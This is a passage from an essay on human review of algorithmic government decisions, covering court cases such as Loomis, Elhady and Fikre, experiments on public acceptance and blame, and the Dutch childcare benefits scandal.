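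The judges in both cases did highly value the system's immediate deletion of data from any face that matches nobody on the list. Holgate and Farbey recall that the Court of Appeal in Bridges called this "crucial", because no human gets an opportunity to look. The great majority of passers-by are therefore protected by the absence of human review, since only a machine handles their data.

### When the judge is the reviewer

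In *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS risk scores, the reviewer was a judge. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the trial judge mentioned his high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the program, but not how it weighed them, because the company that made it treated the method as a trade secret.

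The judge explained his decision more fully than most reviewers do. He gave his reasons in open court, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted his later statement that the scores had made no difference to the sentence. But no one else could confirm how he had reasoned, and any other answer would have put the sentence at risk. He also may not have known how much the scores influenced him.

The court knew even less about how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The manufacturer had offered to file a brief, and she would have allowed it, but her colleagues refused. The court trusted judges to use the score sensibly even though it did not understand how the score was produced.

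The court denied Loomis relief but required future reports containing the scores to include warnings for judges. These say, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have found that the program may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The warnings give judges reason to be careful but nothing to check a score against.

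### The watchlist in court

Loomis knew his scores, but people who sue over the American terrorist watchlist often can't get the government to confirm that they are on it. In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 American citizens said that border officers had repeatedly detained and questioned them because of the list. A district court ruled in 2019 that the system gave them too little protection against mistakes. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in 2021.

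The appeals court held that due process protects people only when the government takes away a recognised liberty, and that delays and searches at airports and borders were not serious enough to count as that. It rejected the plaintiffs' claim of damage to their reputations because the government does not publish the list, and so had not publicly branded anyone a terrorist. The list's secrecy made it hard for the plaintiffs to find out why they were listed, and the court also treated that secrecy as a reason why listing them did them no legal harm.

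The court found that the plaintiffs had lost nothing the Constitution protects, so it did not have to decide whether the process for adding names was adequate. Its ruling would have been the same whether reviewers spent a second or a day on each name. If other courts follow it, how carefully reviewers work will make little difference to an agency's legal position, at least for people whom the list delays but doesn't stop from flying.

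A ban on flying is harder to dismiss as an inconvenience. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government's procedures for people on the No Fly List violated due process. The government then began telling citizens and permanent residents who complained whether they were on the list, and in some cases summarized the reasons. Another appeals court later upheld the revised procedures.

In *FBI v. Fikre*, the government tried to end a lawsuit over the No Fly List by taking the plaintiff off it. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents questioned him in Sudan about his mosque in Portland and offered to remove him from the list if he became an informant. He refused, and sued in 2013. The government removed him in 2016, later declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information", and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

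In March 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. The declaration did not say why Fikre had been listed, so it did not show that the government would not list him again for doing the same things. The ruling let his case continue after eleven years but did not decide whether listing him had been lawful. Without it, agencies could avoid scrutiny by removing anyone who sued and leaving everyone else on the list.

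Rahinah Ibrahim's case revealed more about a reviewer than any other, though it involved no software. Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was arrested at San Francisco airport in January 2005 because she was on the No Fly List. It took her almost nine years to get a trial, and the government repeatedly claimed secrecy. The trial established that an FBI agent had misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes. The form had looked like a considered decision, and the agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. In January 2014 the judge ordered the government to correct its records.

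### 734 names in a day

In the spring of 2025, American courts found out much faster what officials had done. Immigration officials had run the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database and got around 6,400 matches. The database includes people who had been arrested but not charged, or whose charges had been dropped. The Department of Homeland Security then terminated thousands of students' records in SEVIS, the system that tracks whether foreign students are entitled to study in the country.

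One of them was Akshar Patel, a student in Texas whom police had charged with reckless driving in 2018, a charge that was dropped. At a hearing on 29 April, Judge Ana Reyes in Washington questioned a department official about how Patel had lost his record. His name had been on a spreadsheet with 734 students. Within 24 hours of receiving it, an official replied with an instruction to terminate all their records.

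Reyes observed that such a short time suggested nobody had looked into why each student was in the database. Even someone who worked through the night would have had less than two minutes per name. She could see this from two time stamps and the length of a list, without a theory of automation bias or access to an algorithm.

The government also argued that terminating a record did not by itself end a student's legal status. This resembles SCHUFA's claim that it only supplied information. Many judges were not persuaded, because universities had told students to stop working or attending classes, and some students feared arrest. Courts issued temporary orders in dozens of cases. On 25 April, four days before the hearing in Patel's case, government lawyers announced that the records would be restored while the department wrote a new policy.

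The students got their records back within weeks, but the new policy gave officials broader grounds for terminating records. A department that checked each name against those grounds could lawfully reach many of the same results.

### What a claimant needs

The students won quickly partly because universities could see the terminated records and told them what had happened. The football fan has only a string of unpleasant encounters at airports, which he might blame on bad luck or his surname. Without notice, he won't sue, so the other advantages are useless to him.

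People cannot challenge surveillance in an American federal court merely because they suspect they are being watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, which lets the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue because they had not shown that anyone had intercepted their messages or was certainly about to. Few people could show this, since the government keeps that information secret.

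Other countries have ways around this problem. The Ligue could challenge Belgium's law without finding a passenger who had been flagged. In Britain, someone who suspects that the intelligence services have spied on him can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving it, and the tribunal can inspect secret files. If he loses, the tribunal usually tells him only that it has made no determination in his favour. He may never learn whether he was watched lawfully or not at all, but a judge has at least seen the file.

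Courts also differ over which side should lose when facts about a system are secret. The manufacturer's secrecy counted against the defendant in Loomis but against South Wales Police in Bridges. A Dutch court likewise held secrecy against the government in 2020, when it struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a system that looked for possible welfare fraud. The government stressed that people investigated the flags before taking any decision. The judges held that being flagged already had a significant effect on someone's private life, and that they could not verify how the system worked because the government would not disclose its model.

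A court that takes this approach gives agencies a reason to keep good records. Otherwise they have a reason to keep poor ones or, like the Moscow police in Glukhin's case, none at all. Even in good records, time stamps can prove that a reviewer was too quick to have read anything, but a long gap doesn't prove that she was careful, since she may have left a message open while doing something else.

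Questioning the reviewer can fill this gap, as it did in Ibrahim's case, but American law discourages it. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how thoroughly he had studied the record before he signed an order setting fees at a stockyard. The Supreme Court said this should never have been allowed, and compared him to a judge, who cannot be questioned about how he reached a decision. Later cases allow such questioning if there is strong evidence of bad faith. Otherwise, courts presume officials have done their jobs properly.

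The rule is sensible for a cabinet secretary who has hundreds of orders to sign and staff who prepare each one. It makes less sense for an analyst whose only task is to check the machine, because her attention is the safeguard the government relies on. Judges could respect the rule and still learn a good deal if agencies had to log which messages a reviewer opened before she pressed "confirm". In the football fan's case, without anyone having to ask the analyst what she was thinking, the log would show that she had opened none of the earlier messages.

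## Does a human reviewer make the public more accepting?

A log of the messages an analyst opened might persuade a judge, but hardly anyone else will see it. The public usually hears only a brief assurance, such as the London police commissioner's promise that trained officers review every alert. If the critics of nominal review are right, such assurances make people accept systems they would otherwise oppose, even when the review is worthless.

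Researchers have tested this indirectly by describing a government decision to people, varying who or what makes it, and asking how legitimate or fair it seems. These studies measure reactions to a description of review. People whose own cases an official has handled may react differently, but researchers have studied them much less.

### A professional who oversees the decision

The experiment that helps the critics most is in Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022). They recruited 294 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and each rated thirty short scenarios in which a computer program made a public decision, such as which potholes to fix, which neighbourhoods to patrol or which prisoners to release on parole. Respondents read that between 10 and 50 percent of the decisions were wrong. They also read that the organisation hired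 a professional to oversee the decision, that it told citizens a program was deciding, or that it did neither. They then rated their agreement that the decision was legitimate on a slider from −100 to +100. Another 305 people rated similar scenarios in which humans decided.

Decisions with a professional averaged +9, decisions with notice averaged −4, and decisions with neither averaged −26. Purely human decisions averaged −9, so respondents preferred a supervised program to human officials.

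The fairest comparison is between professional oversight and notice alone, because respondents in the scenarios with neither read that the organisation did not inform citizens or supervise the program. That sounds like an admission of wrongdoing and probably lowered the ratings. Professional oversight raised ratings by 11 points compared with notice, and each extra ten percentage points of error lowered them by 11. A program with professional oversight and a 20 percent error rate therefore seemed about as legitimate as one with notice alone and a 10 percent error rate.

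The professional added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health care, but only 2 for potholes, which could easily be due to chance. Waldman and Martin had predicted the opposite, that human oversight would help least when the stakes were highest.

This is the closest support the critics have, because the professional raised the ratings even though the error rates were the same with or without her. Some respondents may have assumed that she would reduce errors in future, since they read about her right after the mistakes. That's a reasonable assumption, and an agency with nominal reviewers would benefit from it.

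But someone who oversees a program might only audit it once a year, which is very different from signing off on each case. The police scenario was about where to send patrols, and didn't put any particular person under suspicion. The sample was not representative of Americans, and people who rate thirty nearly identical scenarios will notice the line about oversight more than they would in a news report. An average of +9 on a scale that goes up to +100 is fairly weak approval.

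In surveillance cases, a human reviewer may even make the public less accepting. Waldman and Martin also found that respondents rated decisions lower when they were based on people's online browsing, by 23 points if humans decided but only 8 if a program did. They suggest that people may doubt whether humans can analyse so much data, or may be aware that humans are biased too. People may also mind a stranger reading about them more than they mind a machine doing it. British judges made a similar distinction when they valued the deletion of unmatched faces before any human could see them. If that is the reason, an analyst who opens private messages could make surveillance less acceptable.

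### When officials usually follow the software

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) came closer to testing nominal review. Its 1,598 participants were also Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each read about one way of making decisions, applied to three cases: searching everyone in a small part of a city for weapons, admitting pupils to a school, and choosing where refugees should live. In one version, officials used software but always did a full analysis themselves. In another, the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", and officials only sometimes looked into a case themselves. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

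| Who decides | All three cases | Weapons searches |
|---|---|---|
| Official with software, always doing a full analysis | 5.20 | 5.02 |
| Official without software | 4.89 | 4.51 |
| Official who usually relies on the software alone | 4.84 | 4.74 |
| Software that no official can overrule | 4.64 | 4.50 |

All these averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants found even unsupervised software tolerable. Across the three cases, a full human analysis raised the rating by 0.56 points and an occasional one by 0.20, about a third as much, so people seem to notice how much work an official does.

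This counts against the idea that any human reviewer will satisfy the public. However, officials who usually followed the software scored about as well as officials who did all the work themselves. An agency could admit that its staff usually follow the software, and people might find that no less fair than leaving all the work to officials.

For the weapons searches, the case most like surveillance, occasional analysis scored 0.24 points higher than software alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculated that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.27 or more, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 0.24.

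Participants expected software combined with a full analysis to be more accurate than an official alone, which largely explains why they found it fairer. Accuracy doesn't explain their dislike of software that decides by itself, since they thought it was about as accurate as an official but still rated it less fair overall. People therefore want a human involved partly for reasons unrelated to catching errors, as defenders of human dignity would expect.

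Even the thinner version isn't quite nominal review, because some cases get a proper analysis and the rest get none, whereas the invented analyst looks briefly at every message. Participants also didn't learn how often officials overruled the software.

### Budgets, visas and appeals

Politicians can make an AI system's proposal more acceptable by passing it themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich report an April 2019 experiment in which 572 volunteers from a German survey panel saw the same annual European Union budget. Some read that politicians had drawn it up, others that AI had, and others that AI had suggested it and politicians had passed it. People accepted the budget as readily when politicians had passed AI's suggestion as when politicians had drawn it up themselves. When AI decided alone, acceptance was about a third of a point lower on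 a five-point scale.

Human approval made the same decision more acceptable, which is legitimation in the critics' sense. But respondents thought the joint version gave citizens less say than politicians acting alone. The result may also overstate how much a watchlist analyst's approval would help, because voters can't elect or remove the analyst.

Other experiments have compared human involvement with different features of a system. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) had 1,213 American adults judge proposals for government algorithms that varied in nine ways. Human involvement, notice, explanations and the option of a hearing each made a proposal more acceptable. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits.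 They found little evidence that human involvement made people more forgiving of a system's unattractive features. Accuracy and cost mattered more to respondents than human involvement, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. An agency that wants public approval might therefore do better to show that its software is accurate and cheap than to advertise its reviewers.

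Martin and Waldman also ran nine surveys about decisions by companies, reported in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). Notices and impact statements generally did not make these decisions seem more legitimate. Offering an appeal helped when a decision had a bad outcome, but it didn't make up for basing the decision on race or on something as arbitrary as the day of the week. An appeal gives the affected person a chance to be heard, which the psychologist Tom Tyler has long linked to people's willingness to accept decisions that go against them. The watchlist analyst doesn't hear from the people she reviews, so the finding about appeals is not evidence that her review would make the public more accepting.

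### A wrong health code

None of these experiments told people that a decision had wrongly gone against them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want each procedure if it affected them personally, and got much the same answers as for the public in general. But people accept a procedure more easily in principle than after it has led to a wrong decision about them.

*Power in the Loop*, a 2026 conference paper, looks at mistakes of this kind in China's health code, the pandemic app that officials in Zhengzhou used against bank depositors. People who were confident that they posed no risk were less likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable if officials had been involved than if a big-data model had made it alone. The difference persisted after the researchers accounted for trust in local and central government.

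Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration (an official status that affects access to public services) were more likely to see full automation as the more legitimate option. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement. The researchers think disadvantaged groups expect officials to treat them worse, while Party members can benefit from connections and flexible rules.

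The study seems to be public only as a conference abstract, which omits the number of respondents, the recruitment method and the effect sizes. It is therefore much weaker evidence than the American experiments, but it directly challenges the assumption that human involvement reassures people everywhere.

The health code was less automatic than it looked. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) describes the intensive and invisible work that kept it running. If the survey result holds up, officials in China have a reason to hide such work and attribute their decisions to the software, much as Moscow police told a protester that the cameras had recognised him. The critics expect governments to exaggerate the human's role, but in this case officials would benefit from understating it.

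Chinese respondents don't object to humans in every role. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment in China that people considered humans more legitimate than AI systems in the role of holding others to account for decisions made with AI. Someone who demands explanations can protect citizens from officials as well as from software, whereas an official who decides who goes into quarantine can abuse that power. The professional in Waldman and Martin's study, who oversees a program, seems more like the person demanding explanations than the official, which may partly explain why Americans liked her.

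### Trust, discretion and stakes

Trust in officials is the most obvious explanation for why American and Chinese respondents reacted differently. It also fits the American results, in which participants clearly preferred human decisions about school admissions but rated a police officer working alone no higher than software working alone in the weapons searches. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that police violence, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had damaged trust in officers. But trust in government can't fully explain the Chinese result, which persisted after the researchers accounted for that trust.

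Fear of discretion explains more. Someone may trust the government in general and still expect a particular official to be prejudiced against her. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an American experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black people were underrepresented in the local force. According to the University of Exeter, people in the UK favoured using AI where they thought officials had too much discretion. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* reports survey experiments in Norway that point the same way, and finds that when officials use AI, citizens sometimes want those officials to be more like themselves. Whether a human reviewer reassures people may depend on whether they expect her to be on their side.

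The evidence on high-stakes decisions is mixed. Waldman and Martin found that human oversight helped most with important decisions, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Araujo and colleagues in which people judged automated decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe.

People's views of a decision probably depend more on whether it went against them than on the procedure used. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants who received a "fail" from an algorithm rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale, nearly twice the largest gap between procedures in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's overall results. People may also forgive software more easily than officials. In Waldman and Martin's surveys, an extra ten percentage points of error lowered ratings of human decisions by 15 points and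 of automated ones by 11. Someone who knows she isn't infectious may think that a model made a mistake but that an official should have known better.

This could produce the Chinese result even if authoritarian rule had nothing to do with it. To find out, researchers would have to give Americans a wrong decision about themselves or ask Chinese respondents about correct decisions.

### From description to experience

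*Balancing automation and discretion*, a study from April 2026, came closer to testing review as people experience it. In the study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing, while a researcher simulated the AI. For some participants the AI decided alone, for some it worked under human supervision, and for others a human decided with its advice. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements.

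With about 14 people in each group, the study could hardly have found any difference. It would have needed about 120 per group to have a good chance of detecting the largest overall difference that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach measured, if the ratings were similarly spread out. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement but it had to be meaningful, not symbolic, though they might not be able to tell the two apart.

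Most people will only ever know the human review of a secret watchlist from a description, so experiments that use such descriptions are a reasonable guide to whether the public would tolerate the system. How people react when officers stop them because of a flag is a different matter, and the experiments are a poor guide to it. Shaun Thompson, for example, took the police to court even though the officers who stopped him had doubted the match.

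None of these studies shows that a better rating changes what a government can do. People who find a procedure a little fairer may still oppose the surveillance, or may not care enough for it to affect their vote. The effect may also change as AI becomes more familiar. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people judged human decision-makers more harshly after researchers prompted them to think about AI decisions.

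### Would acceptance survive disclosure?

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react when told that a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each case or almost never rejects a flag. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's version with occasional analysis comes closest. Some evidence suggests that approval falls when people learn more about what can go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,201 people in the UK, whose trust in government and sense of control dropped sharply once the scenarios spelled out the structural risks of using AI. But that experiment didn't isolate the effect of a human reviewer.

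Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple survey that describes a system for flagging people's messages and divides respondents into four groups. The first group would read that the software adds people to a list by itself, and the second that an analyst reviews every flag. The third would also read that she spends two minutes on each flag, and the fourth that she rejects only five of every hundred wrong flags. If the differences between groups were as small as the 0.24 points in the weapons searches, the researchers would need about 650 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting them.

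If approval fell to the level of the software-only group once people knew how little the analyst did, an agency could win approval through nominal review only by hiding this. Requiring it to publish review times and the results of test cases would then be a simple remedy. If approval stayed high, publishing those figures wouldn't be enough, because people would be accepting the system for having a human analyst even though they knew the analyst did almost nothing.

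## Who is blamed when a flag is wrong?

Surveys about acceptance mostly have people judge a system before it has harmed anyone, but after a mistake, people want to know whose fault it was. Predictions about whom they will blame differ. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone implies that they will blame the reviewer, who was closest to the decision. Others expect people to blame the machine, which would let everyone who relied on it escape blame. Or people may instead blame the senior officials who bought the system, set the threshold and decided how many flags each analyst gets.

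More than one prediction can be right, because someone can hold both an analyst and her minister fully responsible. Some experiments let participants answer this way. Others make them divide responsibility between two parties, so any blame they add to one is taken from the other.

### When the person and the machine both fail

The best-known experiments concern cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The first drove, the second monitored, and each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales.

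In one kind of crash, the first driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. In the first two studies, humans scored about 17 points higher for blame than machines, largely because of leniency towards the machine. A machine that was driving scored 68 when the second driver was also a machine but 57 when the second driver was human, although it did the same thing in both cases.

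The gap was smaller in more realistic studies. It was 11 points when participants read a mock newspaper article, and only 2.6 when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people did the same. The 2.6-point gap is statistically reliable but too small to matter much to anyone's career.

In the other kind of crash, the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver far more, by around 60 points, whether it was a human or a machine.

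If people judge flags as they judge crashes, an analyst who confirms a wrong flag would share the blame with the model, like a driver who fails to correct an automated car's mistake. If she dismisses a correct flag, she would be blamed alone because only she made a mistake, like a driver who overrides the car and swerves into a crash. Confirming would therefore be safer for her, even when both kinds of mistake are equally likely to be discovered.

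*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in office work. In four experiments, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. The human employee's teammate was either a colleague or an AI system, and the story did not indicate which of them was at fault. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two. In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

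The employee's share of the responsibility was between 7 and 14 percentage points higher when the teammate was an AI. The effect sizes (the difference divided by the typical spread of answers) ranged from 0.24, which is small, to 0.71, which is fairly large. In the first experiment, participants took 48 percent of the responsibility when paired with an AI and 41 percent when paired with a colleague, so they still assigned slightly more than half to the AI. The researchers did not register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes the results somewhat less certain.

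This is partly because participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. That perception accounted for about 44 percent of the effect in the experiment that measured it. But an analyst with two minutes and twenty-four seconds per flag doesn't have much freedom either. People who knew about her workload might look for someone above her to blame, but the experiments didn't allow this because the slider had only two ends.

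*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract, describes two experiments with 780 people about a case in which a hospital's AI system wrongly classed a patient as low priority and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. The ratings were similar whether the nurse had to authorise every decision or only stepped in when necessary. When the system was badly designed, participants held the IT staff and the board somewhat more responsible, but the nurse no less responsible. Evidence that an agency bought a bad model might therefore increase the blame on its managers without reducing the blame on the analyst.

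Outside the laboratory, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers who must use algorithmic tools that reduce their discretion. Their employers still expect them to take responsibility if a decision turns out badly for a family. This supports the first prediction, although the paper doesn't count how many caseworkers were punished.

### Hiding behind a machine

The second prediction has some support from an experiment with real money. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's earnings. The delegate was another person for about half of them, and for the rest an algorithm designed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose earnings were at stake could then raise or cut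 the chooser's pay by up to four euros.

After a bad outcome, people who had relied on their own work received an average reward of 85 cents, and people who had delegated to the algorithm received 1.30 euros, a statistically significant difference. In the group that could delegate to a person, the averages were 73 and 83 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't show that the two effects differ. The paper reports no direct test of the difference, but its figures imply that a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five if the true effects were equal. Participants also didn't take much advantage of the algorithm. When they could delegate to an algorithm, 56 percent did, compared with 46 percent when the delegate was a person, and that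 difference could also be due to chance.

The person who escapes punishment in this experiment hands the task over and never checks the answers, like an agency head who buys software. If the result is real, delegating to a machine protects the people at the top but not the analyst who reviews its output.

Survey results differ on whether using AI protects governments from blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens and found that they blamed the authorities less for administrative errors if AI had made or assisted the decision. But the 2,483 people in the Netherlands surveyed by Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) for *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by a human. The two surveys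 asked about different kinds of harm, so national attitudes may not explain the difference.

The Dutch respondents did assign less responsibility if an outside company had developed the algorithm. *A cross-cultural replication of citizens' blame of politicians* (2025), which isn't about AI, found that politicians can avoid some blame for failed services by contracting them out, though the effect is typically smaller in East Asia. An agency that buys its threat scores from a vendor may also avoid some blame.

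How a vendor presents its system may also affect who is blamed. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which some participants read an AI's name, age, height and hobby. People who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind tended to blame it more and the company less.

### Feeling responsible

A reviewer's own sense of responsibility may also affect how carefully she checks a flag. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were.

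Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. In the earlier rounds, the participants with one action also made the best decisions and kept the drone safest, because the AI always left the correct action available and they had no other to choose.

The invented analyst can confirm or dismiss flags, so on this evidence she would probably feel responsible. That might change if she learned that dismissing flags gets people into trouble. Faas and colleagues warn about "pseudo-choices", which seem to give an overseer a say but don't let her prevent the harm. An analyst who believes she has only a pseudo-choice may stop feeling responsible and stop checking, even though she is still on record as the person who decided.

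### A judge releases a drunk driver

Legal scholars often assume that when a decision turns out badly, an official who followed an algorithm's advice is blamed less and one who overruled it is blamed more. American researchers tested both assumptions with a story about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others he has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. He either follows advice to give probation or overrules advice to send the driver to prison.

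In two samples with about 2,800 people in total, participants blamed the judge slightly more if he had followed the algorithm (by 9 percent of the scale) or overruled it (by 6 percent) than if he had decided alone. The difference between following and overruling wasn't statistically significant. In a third sample of about 1,400, neither differed significantly from deciding alone. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame on the judge.

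Participants disagreed in ways the averages don't show. In the third sample, people who trusted experts most assigned about 33 percent more blame to a judge who overruled the algorithm than people who trusted experts least. Some participants who blamed the judge for following the algorithm thought he should have relied more on his own judgment.

However, the judge released the driver in every version, so the experiment only compares different ways of making the same mistake. It can't show how people would react if the judge had jailed someone who would never have driven drunk again. Outside an experiment, nobody would know that jailing that person was a mistake.

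### Why confirming is safer

The analyst faces the same imbalance, since investigators can trace an attack to a flag she dismissed, but a wrong confirmation usually stays hidden. Even if the man on the list never attacks anyone, that doesn't prove he was harmless, and officials may credit the list with stopping him.

A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. As in her original queue, suppose that 4 percent of flags are correct. Suppose also that one in ten of the dangerous people she dismisses will carry out an attack that investigators trace back to her. Blame for an attack costs her 100 units, roughly her career, and a known wrong confirmation costs five, roughly a reprimand. Only one wrong confirmation in 10,000 comes to light. For a flag she hasn't examined, her expected costs are:

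dismissing: 0.04 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.4

confirming: 0.96 × 0.0001 × 5 = about 0.0005

Confirming is about 800 times safer for her. Better information doesn't remove the incentive to confirm. If she reads the argument about the goalkeeper and concludes that the football fan has only a one in 2,500 chance of being dangerous, dismissing him carries an expected penalty of 0.004, and confirming is still about eight times safer.

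Audits can change these incentives. If auditors thoroughly re-examined one in every hundred confirmations, the expected penalty for wrongly confirming a flag would be about 0.05. That is less than the 0.4 for dismissing a flag the analyst hasn't examined, but far more than the 0.004 for dismissing the football fan's flag after reading his messages. A modest audit would therefore give her a reason to read the messages before deciding. The agency could also promise not to punish an analyst who dismissed a flag for good reasons recorded at the time. The numbers are invented, but whatever their exact values, the incentive to confirm remains as long as an attack is much easier to trace to her than a wrong listing.

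Officials may respond to the blame they expect, even if the public wouldn't blame them. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50 percent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that the judges expected to receive less of the blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended leniency. The analyst never gets this protection, because she doesn't see the messages that the model classifies as harmless.

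### From crashes to watchlists

Participants in these experiments knew that something had gone wrong, and usually knew what each party had done. In most watchlist cases, secrecy would keep the public from learning either fact. The people who can harm an analyst's career are her supervisors and official investigators, who know more than survey respondents and may have their own mistakes to hide. Awad and colleagues conjecture that their findings may extend to judges and military personnel, but they expect each field to have its own complications.

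The judge is a closer comparison to the analyst than the driver is, because the judge and the analyst both have to predict whether someone is dangerous. But a judge decides in public, gives reasons and has a recognised duty to use independent judgment. People might expect less of an analyst whose employer gives her a single sentence of text and a score. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a human to make money, and the human decided to hack banks. Participants blamed the human more, and when the researchers swapped the roles, they blamed the AI more. With a watchlist, people might similarly blame the border officer who stops the traveller, even though the officer knows least about why he is on the list.

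The experiments are therefore most relevant to what happens after an attack, and tell us little about wrong listings that never come to light.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, thousands of unfounded accusations became public. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. For several years the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in 2021 that staff weren't told why an application had scored highly. They could examine the parents' documents, but they couldn't check whether there was a good reason for the high score.

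According to AlgorithmWatch's *How and why algorithms discriminate*, a suspicion based on the system's risk indicators was enough for the authorities to penalise families, and tens of thousands had to pay back benefits. Many had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities. Accusations also came from fraud teams, which investigated childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects. In 2014 the teams stopped the benefits of parents who used an agency in Eindhoven, many of whom had a migration background. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the authority had treated 232 families too harshly.

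The authority applied the law in a way that made small errors ruinous. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

The tax authority also kept a separate fraud blacklist, FSV, of about 270,000 people. Staff could add people without proof of fraud, and those listed could be denied a debt settlement. The authority shut it down in February 2020 after press reports. The Dutch data protection regulator later found that it had no legal basis and contained inaccurate and outdated information.

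In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet took political responsibility and resigned on 15 January 2021. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, had resigned in December 2019.

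This fits the third prediction best. Public blame reached the top of the government instead of stopping at the caseworkers or the model. One careless reviewer might explain one wrong accusation but not tens of thousands, and a ministerial committee chaired by Rutte had itself pushed for tougher action against fraud. By contrast, the known punishments in Zhengzhou went no higher than a department head.

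Even so, the senior people faced limited consequences. Rutte's party won the election two months after the resignation, and he became prime minister again. The finance ministry had reported the tax authority to prosecutors over possible discrimination, but the prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection regulator imposed fines of 2.75 million euros over the benefits system and 3.7 million euros over the blacklist, both paid from public funds.

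In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In 2024 she joined the government as the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

The scandal may have made other officials more careful. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) tested Dutch civil servants shortly afterwards and did not find that they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The experiment couldn't establish whether the scandal was the reason.

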